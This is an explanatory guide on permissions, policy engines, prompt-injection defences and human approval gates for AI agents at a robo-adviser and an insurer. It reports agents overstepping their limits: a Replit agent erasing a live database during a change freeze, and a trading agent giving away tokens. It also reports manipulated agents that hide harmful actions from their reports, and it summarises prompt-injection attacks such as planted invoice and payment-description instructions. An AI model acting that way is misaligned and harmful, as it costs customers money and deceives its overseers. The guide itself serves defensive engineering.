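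### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Agents often divide a job among sub-agents, each handling one part. The insurer's claims agent might start one sub-agent to examine the photographs and another to read the plumber's invoice. If both receive a copy of the claims agent's credentials, the sub-agent examining the photographs can also release payments, although it only needs to read the photographs in one claim file.

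*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, a draft posted with the IETF, which develops internet standards, turns this into a rule that software can check. At the start of a session, a signed policy sets out what the agent may do. Each handover to another agent can narrow that policy but not widen it, and a process outside the agent checks every call against the resulting policy. The draft has not been adopted as a standard.

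Limiting each sub-agent to its parent's authority doesn't control the total. If a parent that may pay $1,000 on a claim starts ten sub-agents, each with a limit of $1,000, together they can pay $10,000. To prevent this, the parent has to divide its $1,000 among them, or all ten have to draw on one shared balance.

A sub-agent with few permissions might also get one with more permissions to act for it. The photograph agent can't pay a claim, but it can write "damage confirmed, pay $900" in its report, and a payment agent may treat that as an instruction. The payment agent should treat the report as evidence, and the software should check the payment against the authority of every person and agent in the chain that led to it.

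Accountants have long dealt with a similar problem by separating duties. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes an emerging rule that no single agent should be able to request, approve and execute a payment. The agents need separate credentials, so that an attacker who takes over one can't move money with it alone. But three agents built on the same model may well misread an invoice in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that the payment is right.

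### The policy engine

A policy engine is ordinary software outside the model that applies these rules. The agent proposes an action, and the engine allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. As DX Research Group advises, the engine should examine the exact order or payment about to be sent, not the agent's description of it. An agent may report that it is selling $3,000 of a fund when the order it has written is for $30,000.

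*Context Is Not Authority* (2026) makes the same division for agents in financial markets. It treats news, prices and the model's reasoning as context that can inform a trade but not authorize it. Its system, SAGE-Fin, ties each approved action to a receipt, then rechecks the financial position and uses the result to decide what to authorize next. The recheck catches a common fault, in which an agent works from a balance that its last trade has made out of date.

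Fixed checks can keep up with agents. Over 21 days starting in February 2026, DX Research Group ran 3,505 funded accounts, each with its own agent and with fixed checks around the model. The agents took about 300,000 actions on a blockchain, or roughly 14,000 a day, seven times the insurer's daily claims. The company reports that 99.9% of submitted transactions settled, but that figure counts only transactions that had passed the checks, and it doesn't measure whether the trades were good. The agents traded only 12 assets in a single market, so the results are better evidence for the adviser than for the insurer.

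### SAFR, a reference model from Singapore

On July 3, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper on checks of this kind. MAS developed Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Visa and the insurer Manulife, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. "Runtime" means the moment when an agent tries to act, after the firm has designed and tested it.

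SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent's proposal arrives in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that process it:

- Agent identity matches the proposal to an agent in the firm's register, before any other check.
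- The controls repository holds the rules, which can come from regulation, the firm's policies, product terms and the customer's own mandate.
- The disposition engine tests the action against those rules and chooses an outcome.
- The audit log keeps a record of every decision that nobody can later alter without leaving a trace.

There are four possible outcomes. "Deny" blocks the action, "escalate" holds it until a person decides, and "auto-execute" lets it through. "Observe" also lets it through but flags it for review. This makes it a weak choice for irreversible actions such as payments, because the money has gone by the time a reviewer looks at the flag.

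In the burst pipe claim, the agent proposes to pay $1,500, and the register identifies it as the insurer's claims agent. A rule in the repository limits the agent to paying $1,000 on a claim, so the engine escalates the payment to a handler. The log records the rule that caused the escalation.

The paper gives five factors for deciding how strict to be: reversibility, financial materiality, severity of customer impact, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly, as listed by Boksic (2026) in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*. A denied $1,500 claim scores low on financial materiality and high on customer impact. The list has no separate factor for how soon an error would be noticed, and a firm would do well to add one. Boksic points out that novelty is meaningless until the firm has recorded what its agents normally do. Boksic's employer sells software that makes such records, but the point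 is right. A newly launched agent has no record of normal behavior to compare against, so a firm can't rely on this factor in the first weeks.

Some controls are fixed tests, such as an exposure limit. Others estimate the quality of the agent's evidence, and many of these give only a probability. According to Boksic, the white paper also acknowledges that a sophisticated attack could make an agent declare a false but consistent record of its steps. The engine should therefore get facts from other sources where it can. For example, it can read the policy's start date from the insurer's database instead of relying on the date in the envelope.

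A firm can build SAFR into its agents, so that each produces an envelope before it acts, or place a gateway in front of its systems to intercept calls from existing agents. Fintech News Singapore describes both options. The gateway is quicker to add to an old system, but it protects only the routes that pass through it.

SAFR is not regulatory guidance. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it sets no supervisory expectations and does not claim to predict any. Some vendors have blurred this distinction. For example, Affinidi, which sells software for controlling agents, cites SAFR on its website as showing that runtime controls are "the regulatory requirement". MAS was still finalizing its separate guidelines on AI risk on August 5, when it told Singapore's parliament that they would cover agents, PYMNTS reported. In *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards*, the law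 firm Charltons Quantum makes the plausible forecast that inspectors will eventually ask about SAFR, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore came to shape supervision.

Fintech News Singapore lists trading orders and insurance settlements among the actions SAFR is meant for. The MAS announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), lists uses further from robo-advice and insurance claims: payments and treasury operations, document review in wealth management, and drafting material for clients. An adviser or property insurer that adopts SAFR would be using a sound design with little evidence from its own line of work.

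### A policy for each firm

A policy has to be readable as well as enforceable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that a published statement of scope needs runtime controls to enforce it, and that without the statement, outsiders can't inspect the limits those controls enforce. A compliance officer needs to be able to read the rules to tell whether they match the mandate. The two policies below use SAFR's four outcomes and would each need to be translated into code.

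The adviser's policy for its rebalancing agent:

- Auto-execute: read the account named in the session. Buy or sell the 12 approved funds if the trade moves the account towards its target and uses a current price.
- Observe: the first rebalance after a customer changes the target.
- Escalate: any trade that moves the account away from its target. Any sale that would take the account's total sales above 10% of its value in 24 hours, or 20% in 30 days.
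- Deny: withdrawals, transfers of cash or securities, changes to bank details, changes to this policy, and anything not listed here.
- Across all accounts: when the agent's sales of any one fund reach $10 million in 24 hours, hold further sales of that fund until the head of trading releases them.

The insurer's policy for its claims agent:

- Auto-execute: open a claim file, read the documents in it and ask the policyholder for more. Pay a claim in full if the total is under $750, the policy was in force on the date of the damage, there is no fraud flag, and the money goes to a bank account that the policyholder has had on file for at least 30 days.
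- Observe: payments that meet the same conditions and total $750 to $1,000.
- Escalate: payments above $1,000, every denial or reduction, every fraud flag, and a second claim on the same policy within a year.
- Deny: changes to bank details, payments to any other account, changes to this policy, and anything not listed here.
- Across all claims: when payments without approval reach $60,000 in an hour or $600,000 in 24 hours, hold the rest until the claims manager releases them.

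If two lines apply to the same action, the stricter one wins. A $400 claim with a fraud flag goes to a person.

The adviser's $3,000 rebalance, 6% of the account, goes through without human approval. A person reviews the customer's request for $20,000 to buy a house, because the sale would be 40% of her account and would move it away from its 60/40 allocation. The review would make her wait a little, which is reasonable for a decision of that size.

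The adviser's engine can check nearly every condition against data the firm already holds, such as prices, holdings and the target. The insurer's engine can check the amount, the dates and the bank account, but not whether the pipe really burst. If the agent mistakes a slow leak for a burst and values the damage at $700, the payment meets every condition in the agent's permissions policy. More detailed rules would not fix this, although limits on the total can keep such mistakes from becoming very expensive.

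### Why limits must also be cumulative

Suppose the adviser had capped each order at 5% of the account but set no limit on the total. On a $50,000 account the cap is $2,500, so an agent could sell everything the customer owns with 20 orders, sent within minutes. The cap would also force the agent to split the normal $3,000 sale into orders of $2,500 and $500, so a run of split orders would no longer look strange to anyone watching.

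The insurer's $1,000 cap has the same defect. If a fault made the agent pay $1,000 on every claim, it could pay out $2 million on 2,000 claims in a day without any payment exceeding the cap.

To set the daily ceiling, the insurer needs to know how much the agent pays out on a normal day. Suppose half the insurer's claims qualify for payment without approval, and these average $500 each and total $500,000 a day. A ceiling of $600,000 then leaves some room. The hourly ceiling of $60,000 limits losses more effectively in a sudden failure. At $1,000 a payment, the agent would reach it after 60 claims, and the claims manager would hear about the problem before most of the day's money had been paid out.

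A ceiling can also stop valid payments. After a storm, the insurer might receive twice as many claims, and the ceiling would delay payments when customers need them most. Under the policy, the claims manager therefore decides once whether to release the remaining payments, because sending each held claim to a handler separately could create hundreds of reviews in an afternoon.

The adviser needs a limit on total sales across accounts because of faults like the bad price feed described earlier. With that fault, every account would stay under its 10% limit while the firm sold $300 million of the share fund. If 1% of accounts need a rebalance on an ordinary day, normal sales are about $3 million. A total limit of $10 million would stop the faulty run after roughly 3,300 accounts. It would also stop some legitimate trading after a sharp market move, when many accounts drift from their targets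 together.

Agents can crowd into the same trade even when none of them malfunctions. In DX Research Group's deployment, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same asset within one hour. The agents couldn't message each other, but they all saw the same market, and early purchases changed what later agents saw. An adviser whose accounts all use one model and one set of instructions should expect their trades to be at least as similar.

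How the software counts matters as much as the number it enforces. A few details tend to cause trouble:

- The engine should keep the total for each account, not for each session. Otherwise an agent that restarts gets a fresh allowance.
- Two requests may arrive together. If an account has used $4,000 of a $5,000 limit, two sales of $1,000 can each appear to fit. The engine has to reserve the amount for one before it considers the other.
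- A limit that resets at midnight lets the insurer's agent pay $600,000 just before and $600,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour period prevents this.
- The adviser should add up all sales without subtracting purchases. An agent that sells and rebuys the same fund ten times has a net total of zero, but the customer has paid trading costs each time.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger tokens worth several hundred thousand dollars on paper. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built it a few days earlier and given it a wallet with about $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He wrote in his launch post, which HodlFM quotes, that he had told it to "make no mistakes".

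People on the internet soon created a token named LOBSTAR after the agent and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began giving small amounts to people who asked for help. Then its software crashed. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, one tool's name was too long for the system, and the error ended the session before the framework could save the agent's recent memory. Pash restarted the agent. The new session still had the agent's long-term notes but no record of the tokens already in the wallet.

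On February 22, a user on X asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Pash (pashpashpash), describes what followed. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR to give away and checked its balance only after the purchase. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them all. Some people on X attributed the transfer to a misplaced decimal point. Pash's explanation deserves more weight because he built the system and his account fits the crash.

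Pash valued the tokens at roughly $450,000, and SolanaFloor at $441,000. The agent posted that it had given away a quarter of a million dollars. The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, because there were too few buyers for that many tokens. So the headline figures overstate the cash anyone could have received that day.

A limit of $500 per transfer would have blocked the payment at any of these values, whether the cause was lost memory or a decimal point. Finder, a consumer finance site, recommends spending limits and manual approval for people who use trading agents, but says none of its advice would have stopped Lobstar Wilde, partly because the mistake happened before anyone could react. That reason applies to a person watching the account, but not to a transfer limit, which works without anyone reacting.

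A limit has to cover the right asset. Circle rejects transfers above the limits on its agent wallets, and unless the owner sets others, the limit is 100 USDC a month, or about $100. But those limits cover only USDC and EURC, Circle's digital dollar and euro, so a gift of 52 million LOBSTAR tokens would not have counted towards them. Circle also lets owners restrict a wallet to approved addresses, which could have blocked the transfer to the stranger but would also have blocked the agent's small gifts to strangers. The adviser would leave a similar gap if it limited trades and cash withdrawals but let its agent transfer fund shares to another broker, so its policy also denies transfers of securities.

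## Keeping manipulated documents and messages from using the agent's permissions

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but not whose instructions it follows. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart, which makes prompt injection possible. If an agent follows instructions planted in an email, invoice or web page, it uses its valid permissions on behalf of whoever planted them.

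### Who writes what the agents read

The claims agent is especially exposed to manipulation because most of what it reads comes from people who hope to be paid. If each of the insurer's 2,000 daily claims comes with a message, a photograph and an invoice, the agent takes in 6,000 items a day from outside the firm. An attacker can also reuse the same text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of a single email that is sent to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarizes it.

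The adviser's agent reads news and customers' email, and even account data can contain text written by strangers. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a weakness they found at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. A stranger could send a customer €0.02 with a transfer description that manipulated the bank's assistant into delivering a phishing message. Their company sells security for AI agents and had a reason to publicize the case, but any assistant that reads payment descriptions needs to guard against this. The danger came from what the assistant told the customer, so a limit on its spending would not have helped.

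People relying on an agent may not notice that it has been manipulated. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent's statement that it handled a claim normally is therefore poor evidence that it did.

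If 20 of the insurer's daily claims carried such an attack, about one would succeed every ten days at a 0.5% success rate, and nearly two would succeed each day at 8.5%. Real criminals would probably succeed less often per attempt, since the competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

It is also unclear who would cover the losses from a successful attack. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026, argues that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI, and that regulation has not caught up.

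### Separating reading from acting

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore instructions in documents, but this works only if the model obeys. A stronger design uses one model to read documents and another to act. At the insurer, the first model reads the invoice and has no tools. It fills in a form with the repairer's name, the date, the amount and the account number. The second model can propose payments but sees only the form.

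The reading model may still enter a false amount, but it can't release a payment. Where possible, the form should accept only dates, numbers and choices from a list, because a free-text box for notes would let planted instructions reach the model that acts.

Separation alone does not protect the data in an otherwise correct action. The acting model may properly decide to pay a claim and then use an account number that an attacker supplied. CaMeL, a 2025 design whose lead author had also led the AgentDojo benchmark described below, deals with this by tracking where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains the steps:

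1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the outside documents and extracts values from them. It cannot call tools or send instructions back to the privileged model.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a fixed policy checks the action, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses it.

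With such labels, the insurer could accept a repair amount from an invoice but take a payee's account number only from its own customer database. If someone altered the account number on the invoice, the label would still show that the number came from an outsider.

A firm can also limit an agent's tools before the agent reads anything. An agent asked to summarize a claim file doesn't need a payment tool, and without one, planted text can't make it pay anyone. But an agent that has to pay a claim needs that tool, and planted text could direct the payment to an attacker, so the firm also has to set the payee in advance.

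*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the list of permitted actions change as the agent learns more. A model writes rules for the task and proposes updates to them, and a separate program checks whether each update would allow anything new. Updates that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while any expansion needs approval. In the paper's tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

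The approval matters because the model that proposes updates may have read hostile text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such text could lead Progent to relax its rules. A firm that automatically approves every expansion of permissions still faces this risk.

The insurer handles the same kind of job 2,000 times a day, so its staff can write the rules once and test them, rather than have a model write them. The adviser can go further with routine rebalancing. That job needs only holdings, prices and the stored target, so the session can run without access to news or email, and text planted in them can't reach it.

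### What the tests found

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated set of office, messaging, travel and banking tools that many later researchers have used. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with attacker goals to make 629 test cases. The banking part has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and nine attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Ordinary code checks what changed in each simulated account, so scoring doesn't depend on another model.

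In 2024 tests, the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even with no attack. One attack that correctly named the user and the model succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. When the model had to choose its tools before reading any outside text, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack, as they would be for an insurance payment. With every defence, models also lost 15–20% of useful work under attack.

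CaMeL and Progent both did well on AgentDojo in their original tests. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system (figures cited in Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, 2026), and stopped nearly all the attacks (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept useful work at about the same level, even though the researchers had set it to approve every expansion of permissions. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the rules and each expansion.

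These defences did less well on other models. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested them on 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. Attacks got past Progent on 14 of the 15 because the models wrote rules that were too loose. CaMeL remained secure, but some models failed to write a working program for it, one of them in 68% of runs. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL and PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove planted text, on 40 newly generated cases.

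| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, average of 15 models | None | 16.7% | 50.2% |
| | Progent | 4.9% | 40.6% |
| | CaMeL | 0.1% | 27.2% |
| | CapLite | 0% | 29.0% |
| *The Devil is in the Context*, GPT-4o mini | None | 45% | 70% |
| | PromptArmor | 12.5% | 75% |
| | CaMeL | 5% | 32.5% |

Each case in the second test counts for 2.5 percentage points, so CaMeL's 5% means two successful attacks. Neither test ran CaMeL on the strongest models of 2026, which would probably write working programs more often. A firm using one of those models may therefore lose less useful work, but it should measure the loss on its own tasks.

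In Xu and colleagues' system, CapLite, the model must commit to every action that changes something before reading any outside text. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and any other detail that determines whom or what the action affects. If a recipient appears only in a document, the user has to confirm it. None of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with CapLite than without any defence.

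The insurer couldn't apply that rule unchanged, because the repair amount usually appears only in the documents. The same difficulty is common in banking. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies 11 of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks as leaving a parameter open and only four as fully specified. A sensible compromise for the insurer is to take the amount, but never the payee, from the invoice, subject to its payment limits.

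Checks outside the model can help even when the model is easy to manipulate. Aljumaily and colleagues tested two small Qwen2.5 models, running 156 attacks per model against each defence. The larger model attempted the attacker's action in 84% of runs, but a check tied to the user's task allowed only 7.7% through. For the smaller model, the figures were 64% and 1.3%. A warning in the prompt reduced how often the larger model followed the attacker's instructions from 86% to 55%, but made little difference for the smaller model. These were fixed attacks on old models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a current agent.

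The quality of the checks also mattered. Of 33 attack variants that would have worked without a defence, simple checks on the details of an action would have allowed 18, more careful checks would have allowed six, and permissions tied to the task would have allowed only one.

The strongest current models resist far more attacks by themselves. Anthropic's system card reports a test in which Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best model from another company, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. So the choice of model can make a large difference, but a low score may not last.

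Scores can change when the test changes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that Opus 5, another Anthropic model, scored 2.0% within 15 attempts in July. In September it scored 4.8% on a version with more scenarios and attacks. Anthropic announced an upgrade to Fable in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the results for Fable 5.1 are one version old. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

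No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts when the agent worked through defined tools, but 4.1% succeeded when it operated a computer screen. This is a good reason for the insurer to give its agent a narrow payment tool instead of letting it click through the claims software.

Anthropic's test gives no figure for lost work, which can be large even when an attack fails. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 8.4% of the time, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. For an insurer, a failed attack could still leave a valid claim unpaid.

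### A repair invoice with a new bank account

Suppose a policyholder has a burst pipe and the repair costs $1,150. After the $500 deductible, the insurer owes $650, which its AI agent may pay without approval. The repairer's invoice includes a request to send the money to a new bank account. The repairer may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have altered the invoice.

| Layer | What it does here | What remains if it fails |
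|---|---|---|
| Separate reader | Puts the amount and account number on the form, but leaves out the request | The acting model may read the request and try to follow it |
| Fixed steps | Sets the policyholder's account on file as the payee before anyone opens the invoice | The agent may propose paying the new account |
| Source labels | Refuse a payee's account number that came from an invoice | The proposed payment reaches the policy engine |
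| Policy engine | Refuses any account that the policyholder has not had on file for 30 days | The insurer sends $650 to the wrong account |
| Hourly ceiling | Holds further payments once the total reaches $60,000 | The money already sent may be gone |

The fixed steps stop this attack. The reader also filters out the request, but it is a model and could make a mistake, so the insurer shouldn't rely on it alone. If every layer except the ceiling failed and an attacker used the same trick on many claims, about 92 payments of $650 could go out within an hour.

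The policyholder does not have to wait while the insurer looks into the new account. The agent can pay the $650 into her account on file, and she can pay the repairer herself.

However, the fixed steps, the source labels and the policy engine all rely on the customer database. If a fraudster has already persuaded someone to change the account stored there, none of them will detect that it is wrong. The insurer therefore needs to confirm new bank details through a second channel before it stores them.

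An employee should call the policyholder on a phone number the insurer held before the request arrived, never on one from the invoice or the email. Replying by email is a much weaker check because the fraudster may control the mailbox. The channel also has to be outside the agent's control. If the agent can correct phone numbers, the employee should not rely on a number that changed in the last 30 days, since the fraudster may have supplied it.

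Even a call can fail if the fraudster has taken over the customer's phone line, so the insurer should also send a notice to the customer's older contact details. The 30-day rule then gives the real customer time to object before the agent can pay the new account without approval.

### A false claim within every limit

The policy engine can't verify that a pipe really burst. A claimant with a slow leak could report a sudden burst and send plausible photographs and an invoice that leaves $700 to pay after the deductible, and the agent would pay the claim without approval. The claimant doesn't need a prompt injection to do this, although one could also work by making the reading model record a leak as a burst.

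Aljumaily and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulation. When they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model, 23% of attacks still achieved something despite their strictest check. These attacks put false or misleading content in permitted actions, such as an untrue report, and the researchers concluded that more checks on the details of an action would not stop them. They rated the average harm at only 0.69 out of 10, but they scored the tool used, not the content. An insurer should rate a false damage report much higher, because the report leads to a payment.

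The adviser has a smaller version of this problem. If its agent can choose among several approved bond funds after reading the news, a planted article could steer customers towards one of them, even though every trade would still move the account towards its target. The adviser can avoid this by using a fixed formula to choose the fund.

The insurer can't replace its reading of claims with a formula, so it needs evidence that the claimant does not control. It could phone the repairer on a number from an independent directory to ask about the job, search earlier claims for the same photograph, or send an adjuster to inspect a random sample of small claims. Its daily ceiling limits false payments only loosely, because it is $100,000 above a normal day's payments. About 140 false claims of $700 each could pass without reaching it.

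## Choosing which actions need human approval

A claims handler who studies a claim's photographs may recognize a slow leak that every check in the policy engine missed. But the review costs money and makes the policyholder wait. The law already requires a person to make some decisions. For the rest, the firm has to work out which reviews are worth the expense and delay.

### When a review pays for itself

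An approval gate pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, L is the loss avoided each time the reviewer catches one, and c is the cost of the review and the delay.

Suppose 2% of the insurer's payments are wrong and a handler would catch 60% of those. Each review costs $8 for eight minutes of the handler's time and $4 for the delay, or $12 in total. The handler therefore catches 12 wrong payments in 1,000 reviews, at a cost of $12,000. The reviews break even if each of those payments would have cost the insurer $1,000, the amount above which its policy requires approval.

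If the handler catches only 20% of wrong payments, the threshold rises to $3,000, and reviewing an average claim of $1,500 loses money. The insurer can't tell which threshold applies until it measures what share of wrong payments its handlers catch.

L is often much less than the amount of the transaction. If the insurer usually recovers half of a mistaken payment, L for a $1,500 payment is $750. If the adviser mistakenly sells $3,000 of a customer's investments, the money stays in the account. If prices rise 2% before the adviser reverses the trade, the customer loses $60, plus any tax. With the same error and catch rates, a $12 review of that order would prevent an average loss of 72 cents.

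Under the adviser's policy, a person reviews sales above 10% of an account, or $5,000. A mistake of that size would cost about $100, so the review is worth its cost only if these unusual sales are wrong far more often than ordinary ones. If one in five is wrong, the review saves $12 on average, which just covers its cost. A firm should therefore look for actions that are likely to be wrong, as well as large ones.

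Reviewers also stop some correct actions, and that cost belongs on the right-hand side:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W

f is the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly stops, and W is the harm from each wrongful stop. If handlers wrongly hold up 1% of valid payments and each mistake costs $200 in complaints and rework, the extra cost is $1.96 per review, which raises the $1,000 threshold to about $1,160.

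### Where the formula fails

The formula treats every action as independent. With the bad price feed described earlier, each wrong sale costs about $60, too little to justify reviewing any single order, but the sales cost $6 million across all the accounts. The adviser's $10 million limit on total sales works better here because the head of trading then makes one decision about the other $290 million, where a 2% loss would be $5.8 million.

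An action's average loss can also be small even when its worst loss would ruin the firm. Suppose a type of transfer has a one-in-a-million chance of sending $5 million to a thief. A reviewer who catches 60% of such errors saves an average of $3 per review, less than the review costs. But few firms have enough records to tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten thousand, and at one in ten thousand the review would save $300. It is safer to require approval anyway, or to bar the agent from making such transfers.

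The formula also works poorly for decisions about what a person is owed. A policyholder with a valid $200 claim has as much right to a correct answer as one with a valid $20,000 claim, even though L is a hundred times smaller for the smaller claim.

A list of action types can cover some of these cases. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and anything the user has asked to approve. Its examples of unusual behavior include a delivery route twice as long as the median. The insurer could similarly hold a burst-pipe repair estimate for approval if it comes to twice the median. The adviser could let a nervous customer require approval for every sale above $1,000, even though the formula would not justify it.

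IMDA's framework gives sending messages and making payments as examples of irreversible actions. These examples need not be read as requiring a person to approve every claim payment and letter, since the framework elsewhere describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which the firm has to choose.

### Automatic payment and automatic denial

An insurer that pays a bad $1,500 claim loses $1,500, but when it denies a good one, the policyholder loses that amount and the insurer records a saving. An insurer that counted only its own losses would therefore conclude that reviewing denials is never worth the cost. L has to include the policyholder's loss, which can exceed the claim, for example when a family can't afford to dry out a kitchen and mold spreads.

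At the same rates as before, reviewing a $1,500 denial prevents $18 of loss on average, more than the $12 the review costs. Reviewing a $400 denial prevents only $4.80. The insurer should still review it, because the policyholder is entitled to a correct decision and the total cost is small. At 200 denials or reductions a day, the reviews cost $2,400, or less than 0.1% of payouts on a day when the insurer pays $3 million in claims.

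Automatic payment is easier to defend because it gets money to people quickly and the insurer can cap its losses. Other policyholders still bear those losses through their premiums, and anyone who learns the cap can claim just below it, so the insurer needs to check some of these payments afterwards.

A rule that a human must approve denials also has to cover actions that have the same effect. An agent that cannot deny a claim could still ask for photographs a fourth time, or close the file because the policyholder did not reply. The insurer should send a handler every closure without payment and every claim open for more than, say, ten days.

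### What Allianz does

Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, a system the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under AUD 500 for food spoiled in power cuts. It uses seven agents. A planner starts the work, a cyber agent monitors data security, and others check the policy, look for a storm that matches the claim, screen for fraud and calculate the payment. An audit agent then reviews the process and writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay.

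Maria Janssen, an Allianz executive, says, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." Allianz's AI agents finish their work within five minutes of the customer filing the claim. Allianz says the whole process now takes a day or a few hours, down from several days, so most of that time passes during or after the human decision.

Prevented losses alone would barely justify this rule. If 2% of claims like the article's AUD 250 example were wrong and staff caught 60% of those, each review would save AUD 3 on average, enough to pay for about three minutes of work at AUD 60 an hour. Allianz instead justifies the human decision on grounds of trust and fairness. The reviewer also works from a summary written by an AI agent. If the weather agent matched the claim to the wrong storm, the summary could repeat the mistake, and the reviewer would have to open the weather record to find it.

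Allianz does not apply the rule everywhere. It fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, according to its article *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. That system sends uncertain cases to staff, and customers can always reach a person. The same article describes the Australian safeguard differently, saying that potential rejections go to experienced handlers. This could mean that Nemo now makes some payments without human approval, or only that senior staff handle the difficult cases while others approve the payments.

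The phrase "human in the loop" causes some of the confusion. Janssen calls it a core principle across all of the company's AI, but the article on pet claims uses it for people who monitor a system and can step in, which the Financial Stability Board would call "human-on-the-loop". Anyone who sees the phrase in an insurer's brochure should ask whether a person approves each payment.

The company's plans for larger claims also leave room for automation. In February 2025 Allianz said that skilled professionals must make the coverage and payout decisions in Insurance Copilot, its tool for claims staff. In January 2026 it announced agents for motor and health claims and said that employees take over "especially in sensitive or very complex cases". Nemo and the pet system don't handle anything as contestable as the cause of a leak, so they are weak evidence that a property insurer could safely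 automate the same steps.

### Building one gate

The approval step for the $1,500 burst pipe payment belongs between the policy engine and the payment system. The payment system should reject any payment above $1,000 that arrives without an approval. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, points out that an agent running unattended has nobody to ask, so an approval step exists only if someone builds it. Their example is a coding agent at Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, and nobody saw the exact command before it ran. The user restored the data.

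AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns against letting a model decide which payments need human approval if it has read the same untrusted material as the agent. Text planted in that material could cause the model to rate a payment as low-risk.

The handler needs to see the payment and the evidence for it. IMDA advises keeping the request short and making the risk clear, because long logs are hard to read. AWS warns that review becomes a formality when people see only the proposed action. The insurer can meet both concerns with one screen that shows the payee, the account, the $2,000 estimate less the $500 deductible, the policy clause on sudden bursts, the plumber's description of the cause, the photographs and the rule that stopped the payment. The screen can link to the rest of the file.

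The agent's own reasoning should go behind that link. IMDA notes that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did. A handler who reads "sudden burst, covered" before looking at the photographs may also review the agent's conclusion instead of judging the pipe's condition for themselves.

The handler can simply approve or refuse a payment. IMDA suggests asking for a written justification when the risk is high. For a denial, the insurer could have the handler write the reason in a sentence addressed to the policyholder, which is hard to do without reading the file.

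#### Tying the approval to one payment

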